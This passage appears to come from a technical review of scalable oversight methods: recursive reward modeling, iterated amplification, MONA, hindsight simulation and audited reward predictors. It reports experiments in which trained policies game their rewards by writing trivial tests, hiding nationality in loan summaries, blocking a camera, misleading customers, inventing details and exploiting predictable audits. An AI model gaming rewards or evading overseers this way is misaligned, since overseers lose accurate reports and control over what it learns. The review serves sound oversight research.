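As of late 2026, no published training run appears to have used long human reviews of the policy's own outputs as its verdicts. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), from the investment company Vanguard, is the closest case with human experts. The researchers trained a policy to rewrite search queries so that a search system finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 and explained each grade. The researchers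 turned the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria, checked its scores against expert grades they had set aside, and gave it to a judge model. The reward combined the judge's score with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer. The policy scored up to 6% higher on a standard measure of search quality than policies trained on a pass-or-fail reward. But the experts graded the rewrites only once, before training, and nobody updated the judge afterward.

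Other researchers have used human verdicts that are slow for a different reason. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, trained a predictor on the citation counts of past papers, then used it as the reward for a policy that proposes research ideas. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a similar pair of models. *AlphaResearch* (2025) describes a system that filtered ideas with a predictor trained on peer reviews from ICLR 2017 to 2024.

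In all three cases the verdicts concern papers that people had already written. The policy's own ideas have no citations, and collecting them would mean doing the research, publishing it and waiting for years. Kale and colleagues instead compared the new ideas with past ideas for the same research goal, giving more weight to comparisons with highly cited ones. Their trained policy did better than the untrained one on this test, but the test only estimates impact. The kind of audit this scheme describes would take longer than the model's useful life.

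## How this relates to recursive reward modeling

The verdicts in these training runs came from a measurement, an answer key or a stronger model whose grades the researchers treated as the standard. An expert can miss flaws in a technical report even after 20 hours of checking, and a predictor that matches the expert perfectly will miss them too. Recursive reward modeling tries to improve the expert's verdict by having AI assistants help with the review.

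### Training the reviewer's assistants

Recursive reward modeling comes from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which assumes that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues mention yes-or-no questions as an exception, but even there an explanation of the answer is usually easier to check than to write. Some outcomes are still too hard for an unaided person to evaluate because they are highly technical or their effects appear late, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem.

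The proposed solution starts with a simple, narrow task. A person evaluates the outputs of an agent A<sub>1</sub>, a reward model learns from those evaluations, and A<sub>1</sub> trains on the reward model. Then A<sub>1</sub> helps the person evaluate a more capable agent, A<sub>2</sub>, and so on, with each agent A<sub>k−1</sub> helping to evaluate A<sub>k</sub>. For the technical reports, it could work like this:

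1. An assistant lists the claims in a report that the cited sources don't support. Experts judge these lists, a reward model learns from their judgments, and the assistant trains on it.
2. Another assistant learns in the same way to rerun the calculations.
3. An expert reviews a report with the findings of both assistants and gives a verdict.
4. A new reward model learns from these assisted verdicts, and the policy that writes the reports trains on it.
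5. Once the policy writes good reports, it can help experts evaluate a still more capable system, such as one that plans a whole engineering project.

Each assistant's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps evaluate. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for every reward would be very expensive, but an assistant can summarize the plot, trace how the characters develop and check the grammar. Most educated people could do each of these jobs.

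The parts of the evaluation must also together cover everything that matters. If the assistants check citations and calculations but nobody checks whether the measurements were taken, training can push that unchecked aspect in any direction. One suggested safeguard is for one agent to propose how to divide the evaluation and another to point out what the proposal omits.

Leike and colleagues explain the potential reach of the method with an analogy to logic. Let φ(x, y) be true if report x survives objection y. Ordinary reward modeling resembles the problem of finding an x that a person can check directly. With one assistant, the problem becomes

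∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

or "there is a report that survives every objection." The policy proposes x, the assistant proposes y, and the expert only has to judge one report against one objection. Each further level adds another alternation of "there is" and "for every", which allows harder problems. The analogy relies on the assistant finding the most damaging objection. If it proposes a weak one, the expert may pass a bad report.

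An early application was summarizing whole books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a model summarized short passages, then used those summaries to write summaries of longer passages. People could use the lower-level summaries to evaluate the higher-level ones.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether evaluation stays easier at higher levels. They gave 32 college graduates multiple-choice exam questions. Some answered directly, others answered after reading two earlier answers, and others after also reading two critiques of those answers. On high school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91% across these three conditions, while time per question stayed at about 15 minutes.

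Part of this gain comes from using more people's work. A majority vote among five independent answers, which takes about as much work as the last stage, was right 82% of the time. On civil service exam questions, the vote's accuracy was within about two percentage points of the critiques'. The method also helped with AI answers at first. On harder mathematics questions, people alone got 44% right and the AI model got 63%. People who read two of the model's answers got 69%, those who also read its critiques got 70%, and those given a further layer of critiques got 66%.

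### Better verdicts and earlier verdicts

Recursive reward modeling and the audit scheme both reward the policy with a learned model of someone's verdict. In recursive reward modeling, AI assistants help the expert evaluate the report, which aims to reduce V − T, the gap between the expert's verdict and the report's true quality. The audit scheme predicts the verdict of a long review so that training can use it without waiting for the review, and its audits and recalibration reduce P − V, the predictor's error.

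Each method can fill a gap in the other. Suppose that unaided experts overlook invented measurements in 30% of the reports that contain them. If these reports have no other flaws, a perfect predictor of the experts' verdicts gives them a 0.3 probability of approval, and more audits wouldn't change that. An assistant that compares each table with the raw data files might reduce the experts' miss rate to 5%, and the predictor would then learn to give these reports 0.05.

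Assistance alone doesn't make the review fast enough. If the two assistants cut the expert's time per report from 20 hours to 5, reviewing all 20,000 reports would still take 100,000 hours. Even with 200 experts working in parallel, each training step would have to wait five hours for their reviews, and the run of 100 steps would last more than 60 working days. A reward model removes most of that wait, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* includes one at every level. But the paper describes people giving feedback while the agent trains, and doesn't work out what to do when each piece of feedback takes hours or weeks.

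The two methods are therefore easy to combine. The assisted review becomes the audit, and the predictor stands in for it on reports that aren't audited. The training loop stays the same, except that the assistants examine each randomly selected report and the expert uses their findings to reach V.

The 4,000 hours would now cover 800 audits instead of 200, or 4% of the reports. A developer could also do 600 assisted audits (3,000 hours), then have experts review 50 of the same reports unaided for 20 hours each (1,000 hours). These 50 pairs would show how often the assistants change the verdict. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of their average is about 0.06. Someone would have to examine the disagreements to determine which verdict is right, since the assistants may have found something that the unaided expert missed.

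### How errors pass from one level to the next

The assistants also need training, and checking their work takes time. A developer might reward the citation assistant using predicted verdicts on its lists, just as it rewards the policy using predicted verdicts on its reports. Errors in the predictor used to train the assistant can then affect the policy's training, because the expert uses the assistant's lists to review the policy's reports.

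Suppose that some reports cite a real paper for a result it doesn't contain. The expert catches 95% of these false citations when the assistant lists them and 25% when it doesn't. If the assistant lists 80% of them, the expert catches

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.81

Now suppose the lower predictor gives high scores to short, confident lists. Training leads the assistant to omit errors that need a long explanation, so it lists only 40% of the false citations. The share of false citations the expert catches falls to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.53. Reports with a false citation and no other flaw now pass 47% of audits, up from 19%. Recalibration raises P for these reports to match, so the policy loses less reward for false citations.

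Audits of the reports can't reveal this, because P and V both contain the assistant's error and so agree on average. The developer has to audit the assistant's lists as well, or compare assisted verdicts with unaided ones. If an expert can check a list in half an hour, auditing 200 lists takes 100 hours, or 2.5% of the budget.

The low figure of 25% for errors the assistant doesn't list is realistic, at least for ordinary raters. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a statement was true. Some raters worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet with reasons, or worked through subquestions where Google's Gemini had filled in the answers it was confident about. The table shows the accuracy of groups of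 three raters on questions the standalone model got wrong, and on all questions.

| Assistance | Model's errors corrected, raters alone | Model's errors corrected, with assistance | Accuracy on all questions, raters alone | Accuracy on all questions, with assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% | 20.6% | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Subquestions (Gemini) | 36.2% | 21.8% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

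The raters became more accurate where the model was right and less accurate where it was wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed, and a developer who measured only that would miss the problem. The raters also identified only 81% and 85% of unsafe plans with the two kinds of assistance, compared with 90% alone. On one dataset, when the model's top-ranked answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a candidate picked the right one, even though the interface hid the model's ranking.

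These raters weren't experts with hours to spend, and the assistants hadn't been through the training that recursive reward modeling proposes. The comparison also wasn't a controlled experiment, and on two datasets the assistants couldn't search the web while the standalone models could. More encouragingly, *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model answered questions better than either did alone, but notes that the benefits of such teamwork depend heavily on the task. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people find it especially hard to add anything when the AI rates better than they do.

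If every level has to work for the top level to work, and the levels fail independently, their chances of success multiply. Three levels that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed 73% of the time. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses such a product to model chains in which each AI system oversees a slightly stronger one that tries to defeat it. Across four games, the estimated chance of success ranged from 9% to 52% when the final system was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. In chess, a player with that advantage is expected to score about ten points out of eleven.

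Ordinary mistakes needn't multiply like this, since a later level can catch an earlier level's error. Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes grow or shrink from level to level. They suggested using several different agents at each level, or training agents to look for earlier mistakes. If the growth has a limit, they thought one could argue by induction, from one level to the next, that the whole chain is safe.

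Using the same model at several levels makes errors harder to catch. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) considers code models that learn from their own earlier programs. An AI reviewer that changes along with the model can mistake the model's worsening style for high quality. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written code reviews can become more favorable while the code gets worse.

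### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification trains a fast model to imitate a slow process in which a person works with copies of that model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a person who splits a hard question into subquestions, gives each to a copy of the model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. This makes its copies more useful in the next round, so the person can answer harder questions. Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as a version of iterated amplification in which the model learns from a reward instead of imitating answers.

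The iterated amplification experiments used five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The models learned these tasks almost as fast as models trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while iterated amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions and combine answers. A simple program did the splitting in place of a person, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real problems this way.

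Even this method contains a predictor, a model that Christiano and colleagues trained to imitate the person's decisions and so save the person's time. They kept updating it because the answers to the subquestions changed as the main model improved. Recalibration is necessary for the same reason. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) suggested letting the main model replace the person for a fixed share of questions, or more often when it is confident, much as in Christiano's counterfactual loop.

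The relation to audits is closest if the question is always "Would this report pass?" The fast model then predicts the verdict, and the person working with its copies carries out the extended review. Because the model helps produce the verdicts it learns from, its mistakes can persist.

A later paper, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), examines when a model can learn from labels it builds by combining its own answers to the parts of a problem. Suppose each problem has two parts, the model gets each part wrong 10% of the time, and an error in either part makes the label wrong. Then 90% of the labels are right if the errors fall on the same problems, but only 80% are if they fall on different ones. The labels can still improve the model as long as they are wrong less often than its direct answers.

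The helper in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) is a weaker model that criticizes the stronger model's answers. The stronger model learns to answer without the criticism as it would have answered with it. The critic only has to give useful guidance that doesn't mislead, so it doesn't need to have the right answer or judge which answer is better.

### MONA

The methods so far reward a finished output. When a task has several steps, ordinary reinforcement learning also gives an early step credit for later rewards, so a model can learn to do something early that makes the later evaluation easier to pass. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval." The reward for step i is

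r<sub>i</sub> = immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. Nothing that happens later changes the reward for the step.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write simple tests that almost any code would pass. It got a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on proper tests it hadn't seen.

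In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality determined the correct decision. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing a Welsh applicant's finances more favorably than those of an otherwise identical English one. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

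MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes the expected tests and returns their answers. If the policy writes a whole technical report before it receives any reward, the report is one step, and MONA adds no protection. MONA could help if the policy received separate rewards for the plan, the measurements, the calculations and the text.

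The approval for each of these steps could be a predicted verdict. Farquhar and colleagues say the overseer's forecast could come from a prediction market or an entire research project, both far too slow to give a reward in real time. But they warn that the approval must not depend on what actually happens after the step.

In a further loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and its result served as the approval for the summary. The trained model again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality, this time to the frozen copy. A prediction market could have the same problem. Traders might notice the hidden clue and forecast a good result because of it, without anyone realizing why.

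If reviewers in an extended review judge whether a plan makes sense, the predictor learns to approve plans that experts understand. If they wait to see whether the plan succeeds, the predictor learns to forecast success, including success through cheating that the reviewers don't notice. But when only plans that experts understand are approved, the policy won't learn good strategies that would surprise them. For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but proposed it for future systems whose cheating people might not detect.

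*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect approval signal with learned predictors in one of MONA's original test environments. An agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Two small models estimated the chances of the intended behavior and of cheating, and the difference between the estimates served as the approval signal.

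| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned, calibrated approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned approval prevented cheating, but the agent also rarely completed the task, so it had few chances to cheat. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Longer training might improve the result or bring the cheating back.

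### Hindsight simulation

MONA relies on an overseer's forecast, which the policy's output can distort. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that falsely tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution. The customer expects to be happy with the purchase and rates the chatbot highly. Training on such ratings teaches the chatbot to create false expectations.

After the conversation, hindsight simulation uses a model to simulate what the customer buys and whether it meets their needs. The customer sees this result before giving a rating. The chatbot can't gain by distorting the simulated result, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation contains mistakes.

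During training, a language model simulated both the customers and the consequences. Then 200 people each used a chatbot trained on either immediate ratings or ratings given after the simulation. They rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs.

| Result | Immediate ratings | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
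| Rating after seeing the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the result hardly differ, so the immediate feedback couldn't have identified the better chatbot.

Hindsight simulation and predicted reviews both replace a quick judgment with an estimate of a better-informed one. Simulation gives the evaluator something concrete to judge, but nothing corrects it if the simulated consequences are wrong. In the shopping task, a list of product features was enough to determine whether a television met the customer's needs. But simulating what happens to someone who relies on a technical report requires knowing whether the report is right, which is what the 20-hour review is meant to establish. Real audits could show how often the simulated consequences match what reviewers find.

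Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can reduce dishonesty within a single answer, but they oppose using it. They argue that rewarding outcomes brings back cheating over several steps, as their loan experiment showed. They expect forecasts, combined with other methods against cheating within a step, to be safer for very capable systems. The television example shows how easily a quick forecast can be wrong, so this approach depends on forecasts that take far more effort than a customer's rating.

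Two later methods use people's reactions instead of distant consequences. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) takes what followed a reply, such as a user's correction or a tool's result, and turns it into a short hint about how the reply could have been better. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains an assistant to predict how a user would respond to each draft before it shows one. The user replies only to the draft shown, so a simulated user supplies replies to the others. Like an audit sample, the shown drafts provide real reactions for only a few cases, but they aren't a random sample because the assistant chooses them.

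### Comparing the methods

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that wherever errors can compound, a system needs a point where information tied to the intended goal re-enters. In the table below, "reality" means such information, either a fresh human judgment or a measured result.

| Method | Who gives the verdict | What the policy is rewarded on | When reality enters | Main point of failure |
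|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted extended review | An expert, after hours or weeks of work | The predicted verdict | At each audit | The policy finds outputs that the predictor overrates |
| Recursive reward modeling | A person with AI assistants | A reward model's estimate of the assisted verdict | Whenever a person evaluates an output or an assistant's work | The assistants miss a flaw and the person relies on them |
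| Both combined | An expert with AI assistants, on sampled outputs | The predicted assisted verdict | At audits of the outputs and of the assistants' work | An assistant's error enters both the verdict and the prediction, so they agree |
| Iterated amplification | A person who splits a question and combines a model's answers | Nothing in the original experiments, where the model imitates the combined answer | When the person splits a question or combines answers | The question doesn't split well, or the partial answers are wrong |
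| MONA | An overseer who forecasts the value of each step | The immediate reward plus the forecast | In the immediate reward and the overseer's judgment, but not through later results | The policy cheats within one step, or the overseer rejects good steps that are hard to understand |
| Hindsight simulation | An evaluator who sees simulated consequences | The evaluator's rating, or a model of it | Only if people give the ratings or real results inform the simulation | The simulation leaves out or misjudges an important consequence |

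## How the trained model exploits the predictor's errors

A predictor that is right on average can still lead to bad training updates. An output may get a high predicted verdict because it is good or because the predictor overrates it, and training makes it more likely in either case. AI-assisted reviews don't change this, since the policy still trains on a learned model's scores. The more strongly training optimizes for high scores, the more the predictor's errors affect what the policy writes.

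### The best of 100 outputs

The simplest case involves no training at all. A policy writes 100 outputs for one task, and the developer keeps the one with the highest prediction. Suppose that true quality T follows a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the prediction is P = T + Z. The predictor's error Z is independent of T and also standard normal. (In this example, scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.)

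The variance of P is 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winner's prediction averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. The expected true quality of an output with prediction P is

E[T | P] = P × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(Z)) = P/2

The output with the highest predicted score therefore has a true quality of only about 1.8, although the average error over all 100 outputs is zero. A predictor without errors would have picked an output with a quality of 2.5.

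Choosing from 10,000 outputs raises the prediction for the winner to about 5.4 and its true quality to about 2.7. The gap grows from 1.8 to 2.7, but quality still improves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that noise like this cannot make quality fall as the prediction rises, so an actual decline in quality must have another cause.

### What calibration fixes

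A developer who knows that the errors vary as much as the quality does can halve every prediction. The same output still has the highest prediction, but that prediction falls to 1.8, which closes the gap. Training a predictor on squared error makes this correction automatically, because the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average verdict given everything the predictor can read.

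Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if each prediction equals the expected quality given the predictor's training data, a policy that chooses outputs using only those data has the same average predicted and real reward, however strongly it optimizes. The proof fails when the policy has information about quality that the predictor lacks. Similarly, Arbital's *Informed oversight* argues that an overseer's estimate is a safe reward for an agent to maximize only if it is efficient relative to the agent, so that the agent can't predict the direction of its error. That is hard to achieve even when the overseer is smarter than the agent.

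A predictor calibrated on past outputs loses that calibration when the policy shifts toward reports that look the same to the predictor but pass the review less often, such as those with invented tables of measurements described earlier.

Training can also lead to outputs unlike any in the predictor's data. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the data, the predictor may learn that longer is always better, and the policy then writes answers so long that this is no longer true. The researchers had seen policies do this in other experiments.

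### The first careful measurement

Researchers had often noticed overoptimization before 2022, but measuring it requires many human judgments. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the labels to train predictors with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each predictor, either by choosing the answer it scored highest out of n or by reinforcement learning.

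The predicted score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. The researchers measured how far a policy had moved with the KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to write the answers it now writes. Writing d for its square root, the true score followed

- d(α − βd) for the best of n
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

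where α and β depend on the predictor. For the best of n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) with a value of α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the distance that the policy can usefully move and the quality it reaches. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data on up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger predictors and more labels raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the predictors did little better than chance. The 200 audits in the running example would have been far too few in 2022, although a current language model starts with much more background knowledge. A larger policy didn't overoptimize more than a smaller one, but Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for future policies that can deliberately manipulate the predictor.

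### Several rounds of retraining

Gao and colleagues also estimated how much a developer gains by retraining the predictor along the way. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a freshly trained predictor, its final quality rises by

β × d × log(k)

Retraining reduces the damage from unfamiliar outputs, which β mostly reflects. It does not reduce the effort lost to noise, as in the best-of-100 example. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd.

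*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds with small models, using a much larger reward model as the standard. In each round, the policy answered 1,000 instructions, the larger model compared pairs of answers, and a new predictor trained on the comparisons. The policy then trained against that predictor for 6,000 steps.

With the first predictor, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough, but it stayed positive in later rounds. The improvements shrank after the third round, roughly as the formula suggests, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth. The formula fits only loosely because the best-performing version restarted the policy every round, while the formula assumes the policy continues from the previous round.

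Training the predictor on the comparisons from all rounds worked clearly better than using only the newest ones. Restarting the policy from its initial version each round also worked clearly better than continuing from the latest one, because a policy that had overoptimized usually couldn't recover. Prolonged training had left its outputs with little variety, so they included few better answers for the reward to reinforce.

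For the technical reports, this means keeping all the old verdicts and considering a restart after a major recalibration. Restarting halfway through the run would take about two days of computing but no expert time.

### Inventing details or avoiding the question

The studies above show how much quality a policy loses. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) also examines what the policy learns to do instead. In economics, rent-seeking means obtaining income, for instance from a regulator's decision, without producing anything of value. In the paper's analogy, the policy is a firm, the predictor is its regulator, and rent is P − V, the part of the predicted score that real quality doesn't support.

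The policies and predictors were built from three families of small open models, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2. All the predictors trained on comparisons from the same pool, to which each family contributed equally. The verdict was the average score of two larger reward models, and two judge models from an unrelated family matched it on about 86% of pairs. The scores are in standard deviations, so P and V are directly comparable.

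In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen and Llama policies against Qwen and Llama predictors of equal accuracy, running each combination three times. Each run lasted 600 steps with 512 answers per step. They then asked the policies 300 factual questions and 300 questions about studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that don't exist. The fourth column of the table shows the share of the rise in P that had no matching rise in V.

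| Policy | Predictor | Factual questions left unanswered | Predicted gain with no real gain | Factual questions answered correctly | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 10% | – | 41% | 83% |
| Llama | Before training | 21% | – | 35% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 41% | 35% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 61% | 30% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 43% | 21% | 17% |
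| Llama | Llama | 98% | 66% | 2% | 30% |

Between 41% and 66% of the predicted gain did not correspond to any real gain. The verdict stopped improving but did not collapse. In one run, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while the unsupported share of the predicted gain grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The researchers think the Llama policies did worse because they started out weaker, leaving less real quality for training to add.

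The two predictors led to opposite habits. Before training, the Qwen predictor scored answers with invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest statements of uncertainty, and both policies trained against it learned to invent details almost every time. The Llama predictor did not score invented details higher on the Qwen policy's answers, and it favored answers that looked diligent. Policies trained against it often explained how to look up the answer to a factual question instead of answering it. The Llama predictor's early scores don't fully explain this habit, because on the Llama policy's answers it scored invented details up to 0.56 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty.

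Training did not amplify every error. Both predictors gave answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion about the same score as other answers, though the verdicts on the agreeing answers were 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Training barely changed how often the policies agreed with wrong suggestions, because the update does not favor a behavior that scores the same as the alternatives. The researchers conclude that training amplifies errors the predictor rewards but does not remove errors it fails to detect.

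Simpler features explain some of the unsupported gain. The researchers removed formatting such as bullet points from the answers and scored them again. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unsupported gain when both models were Qwen, but at most 4% under the Llama predictor. Longer answers accounted for another 14% to 30%, depending on the combination of models. Together, such features explain up to half of the unsupported gain.

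### Audits that carry a fine

Wang, Du and colleagues next added audits to the runs with a Qwen policy and a Qwen predictor. In ordinary recalibration, a verdict changes the predictor. Here the predictor stayed the same, and the verdict replaced the reward of the audited answer, minus a fine if the answer had been badly overrated:

R = V − F × max(0, P − V − τ)

F sets the size of the fine, and τ is a tolerance that covered 90% of answers before training. Answers without an audit still received P. With an audit probability of q, the researchers kept q × F equal to 1 while making audits more frequent and fines milder. For an answer overrated by more than τ, the average reward is then

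(1 − q)P + q[V − F(P − V − τ)] = V + τ − q(P − V)

Overrating beyond the tolerance therefore adds nothing to an answer's average reward, whichever combination of audit chance and fine the developer chooses. The reward for a single answer varies far more when fines are rare and severe. If an answer is overrated by 0.5 more than the tolerance, the fine is 25 when the chance of an audit is 2%, and 2.5 when the chance is 20%.

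In the table, quality is the share of 300 prompts on which the two judge models preferred the trained policy's answer to the untrained policy's.

| Training | Answers audited | F | Quality | Predicted gain with no real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| Verdict replaces the reward, no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| Rare, severe fines | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
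| Frequent, mild fines | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| Verdict for every answer | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −26% |

Each tenfold increase in the audit probability raised quality by about 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.5. Rare, severe fines halved the unsupported gain but hardly improved the answers, probably because a few heavily fined answers dominated each update, the variance problem of rare corrections again. The last column is less reliable than the judges' preferences because audits train the policy directly on the verdicts used to calculate that column.

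The comparison keeps the expected fine constant, but not the number of audits. In a run of 307,200 answers, a 2% audit rate means about 6,000 audits and a 20% rate means about 61,000. Each audit takes 20 hours, and the developer pays for audits, not fines, so these results don't show whether many mild fines work better than a few severe ones on the same budget. The 1% audit rate in the running example is lower than any rate in the study, and even at 2% the fines barely helped. With so few verdicts, using them to correct the predictor seems more promising.

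For the targeted audits, the program scored each answer with the main predictor and with one from another model family, and audited the answer if the main predictor's score was higher by more than a fixed threshold. The researchers chose a threshold that selected 5% of answers before training, but it selected 8.2% during training because the two predictors disagreed more as the policy changed. Targeted audits raised quality by 0.26 percentage points per thousand audits, compared with 0.28 for random audits of 5% of answers. The targeted version produced a better policy overall, by 2.2 percentage points, but that difference could be due to chance.

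### Audits the policy can't foresee

Fines work only if the policy can't tell which answers will be audited. Joshua Gans and Richard Holden studied this in *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (2026). According to *Blindfold* (2026), they found that random oversight deters a payoff-maximizing agent only if the agent can't learn before it acts whether an audit is coming.

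Suppose a flaw raises the reward by 1, the fine is 20 and the audit probability is 5%. The expected fine is 1, which cancels the gain. Now suppose the agent can recognize two equally common kinds of task, and 10% of one kind is audited and none of the other. The overall rate is still 5%, but the expected fine is 2 for the first kind and zero for the second, so the flaw still raises the agent's expected reward on half the tasks.

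Wang, Du and colleagues saw a tentative sign that policies adapt to an audit rule they can predict. Drawing audits at random after the output is complete avoids the problem. For draws that have to happen while an agent is still working, *Blindfold* proposes keeping the result secret until the agent has committed to its output.

### Which outputs to audit

Three studies compared random audits with targeted ones and reached different conclusions.

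| Study | How it chose targeted audits | What a verdict changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM2LM | Highest predicted gain | The records in the predictor's prompt | Targeted audits led to a better policy |
| Ye and Benton | Varying scores from the predictor, or disagreement between predictor and expert | The predictor's prompt | No rule improved agreement with the expert |
| Wang, Du and colleagues | Disagreement between two predictors | The reward of the audited answer | About equal per audit |

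The number of audits is a likely reason. LM2LM ran only 31 experiments in its first round, and a random sample of that size has a 20% chance of missing a flaw that occurs in 5% of outputs. Wang, Du and colleagues ran 15,000 random audits, which would almost certainly have included such a flaw.

The rules also had different targets. LM2LM checked the outputs that training was about to make more common. Disagreement between two predictors can't reveal an error that both make, such as failing to check facts. Ye and Benton measured how well the predictor agreed with the expert overall, and a targeted audit could improve the predictor's scores for the few highly rated outputs that matter most in training without changing that measure much.

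LM2LM's advantage may also be partly luck, since one misleading result caused much of the damage in its random version. A developer with 200 audits could sensibly compromise by using perhaps half on random reports, to keep the estimate of the average error unbiased, and half on the reports with the highest predictions. If the developer records each report's chance of selection, all 200 audits can still contribute to that estimate.

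*Audit Where Hacks Pay* adds a consideration that none of these rules uses. When training compares several answers to the same task, an audit matters only if it changes the differences between them. Suppose that k of K answers pass an automatic test by cheating and the rest fail, with a reward of a for passing and b for failing. Li and colleagues show that each cheating answer then exceeds the group's average by

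(a − b)(K − k)/K

With K = 8, a = 1 and b = 0, a single cheating answer is 0.875 above the average. If all eight answers cheat, none is above the average, and penalizing them all equally has no effect. Audits are therefore most useful while only some of the answers to a task have a flaw. Once every report for a task contains invented measurements, a lower reward can't remove them until the policy happens to write a report without them. This is another reason to restart a policy that has overoptimized.

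### Quick judgments the policy can influence

A predictor that uses an expert's one-minute judgment of each report has another weakness, because the policy wrote the report and can influence that judgment. If training finds a style that impresses people in one minute, the quick judgments become more favorable and the predictor raises P, even if it correctly captured how such judgments used to relate to verdicts.

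*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes an experiment with this kind of flaw. A language model gave clues in a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A good clue leads a partner to pick as many of six good words as possible before picking one of four bad words. Programs acted as the overseers and scored the clues.

The policy trained with a careful overseer gave clues that led its partner to 3.29 good words on average. The policy trained on the scores of a negligent overseer, which ignored two of the bad words, averaged 2.78 good words, although that overseer scored it at 4.22.

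The remedy was a second model that learned to point out bad words the partner might pick, so that the overseer only had to check its claims. The policy's clues then averaged 2.95 good words, whether or not the overseer was negligent. But the second model didn't help with an overseer who considered every word and misjudged how risky some were, and the average in that case was 2.60.

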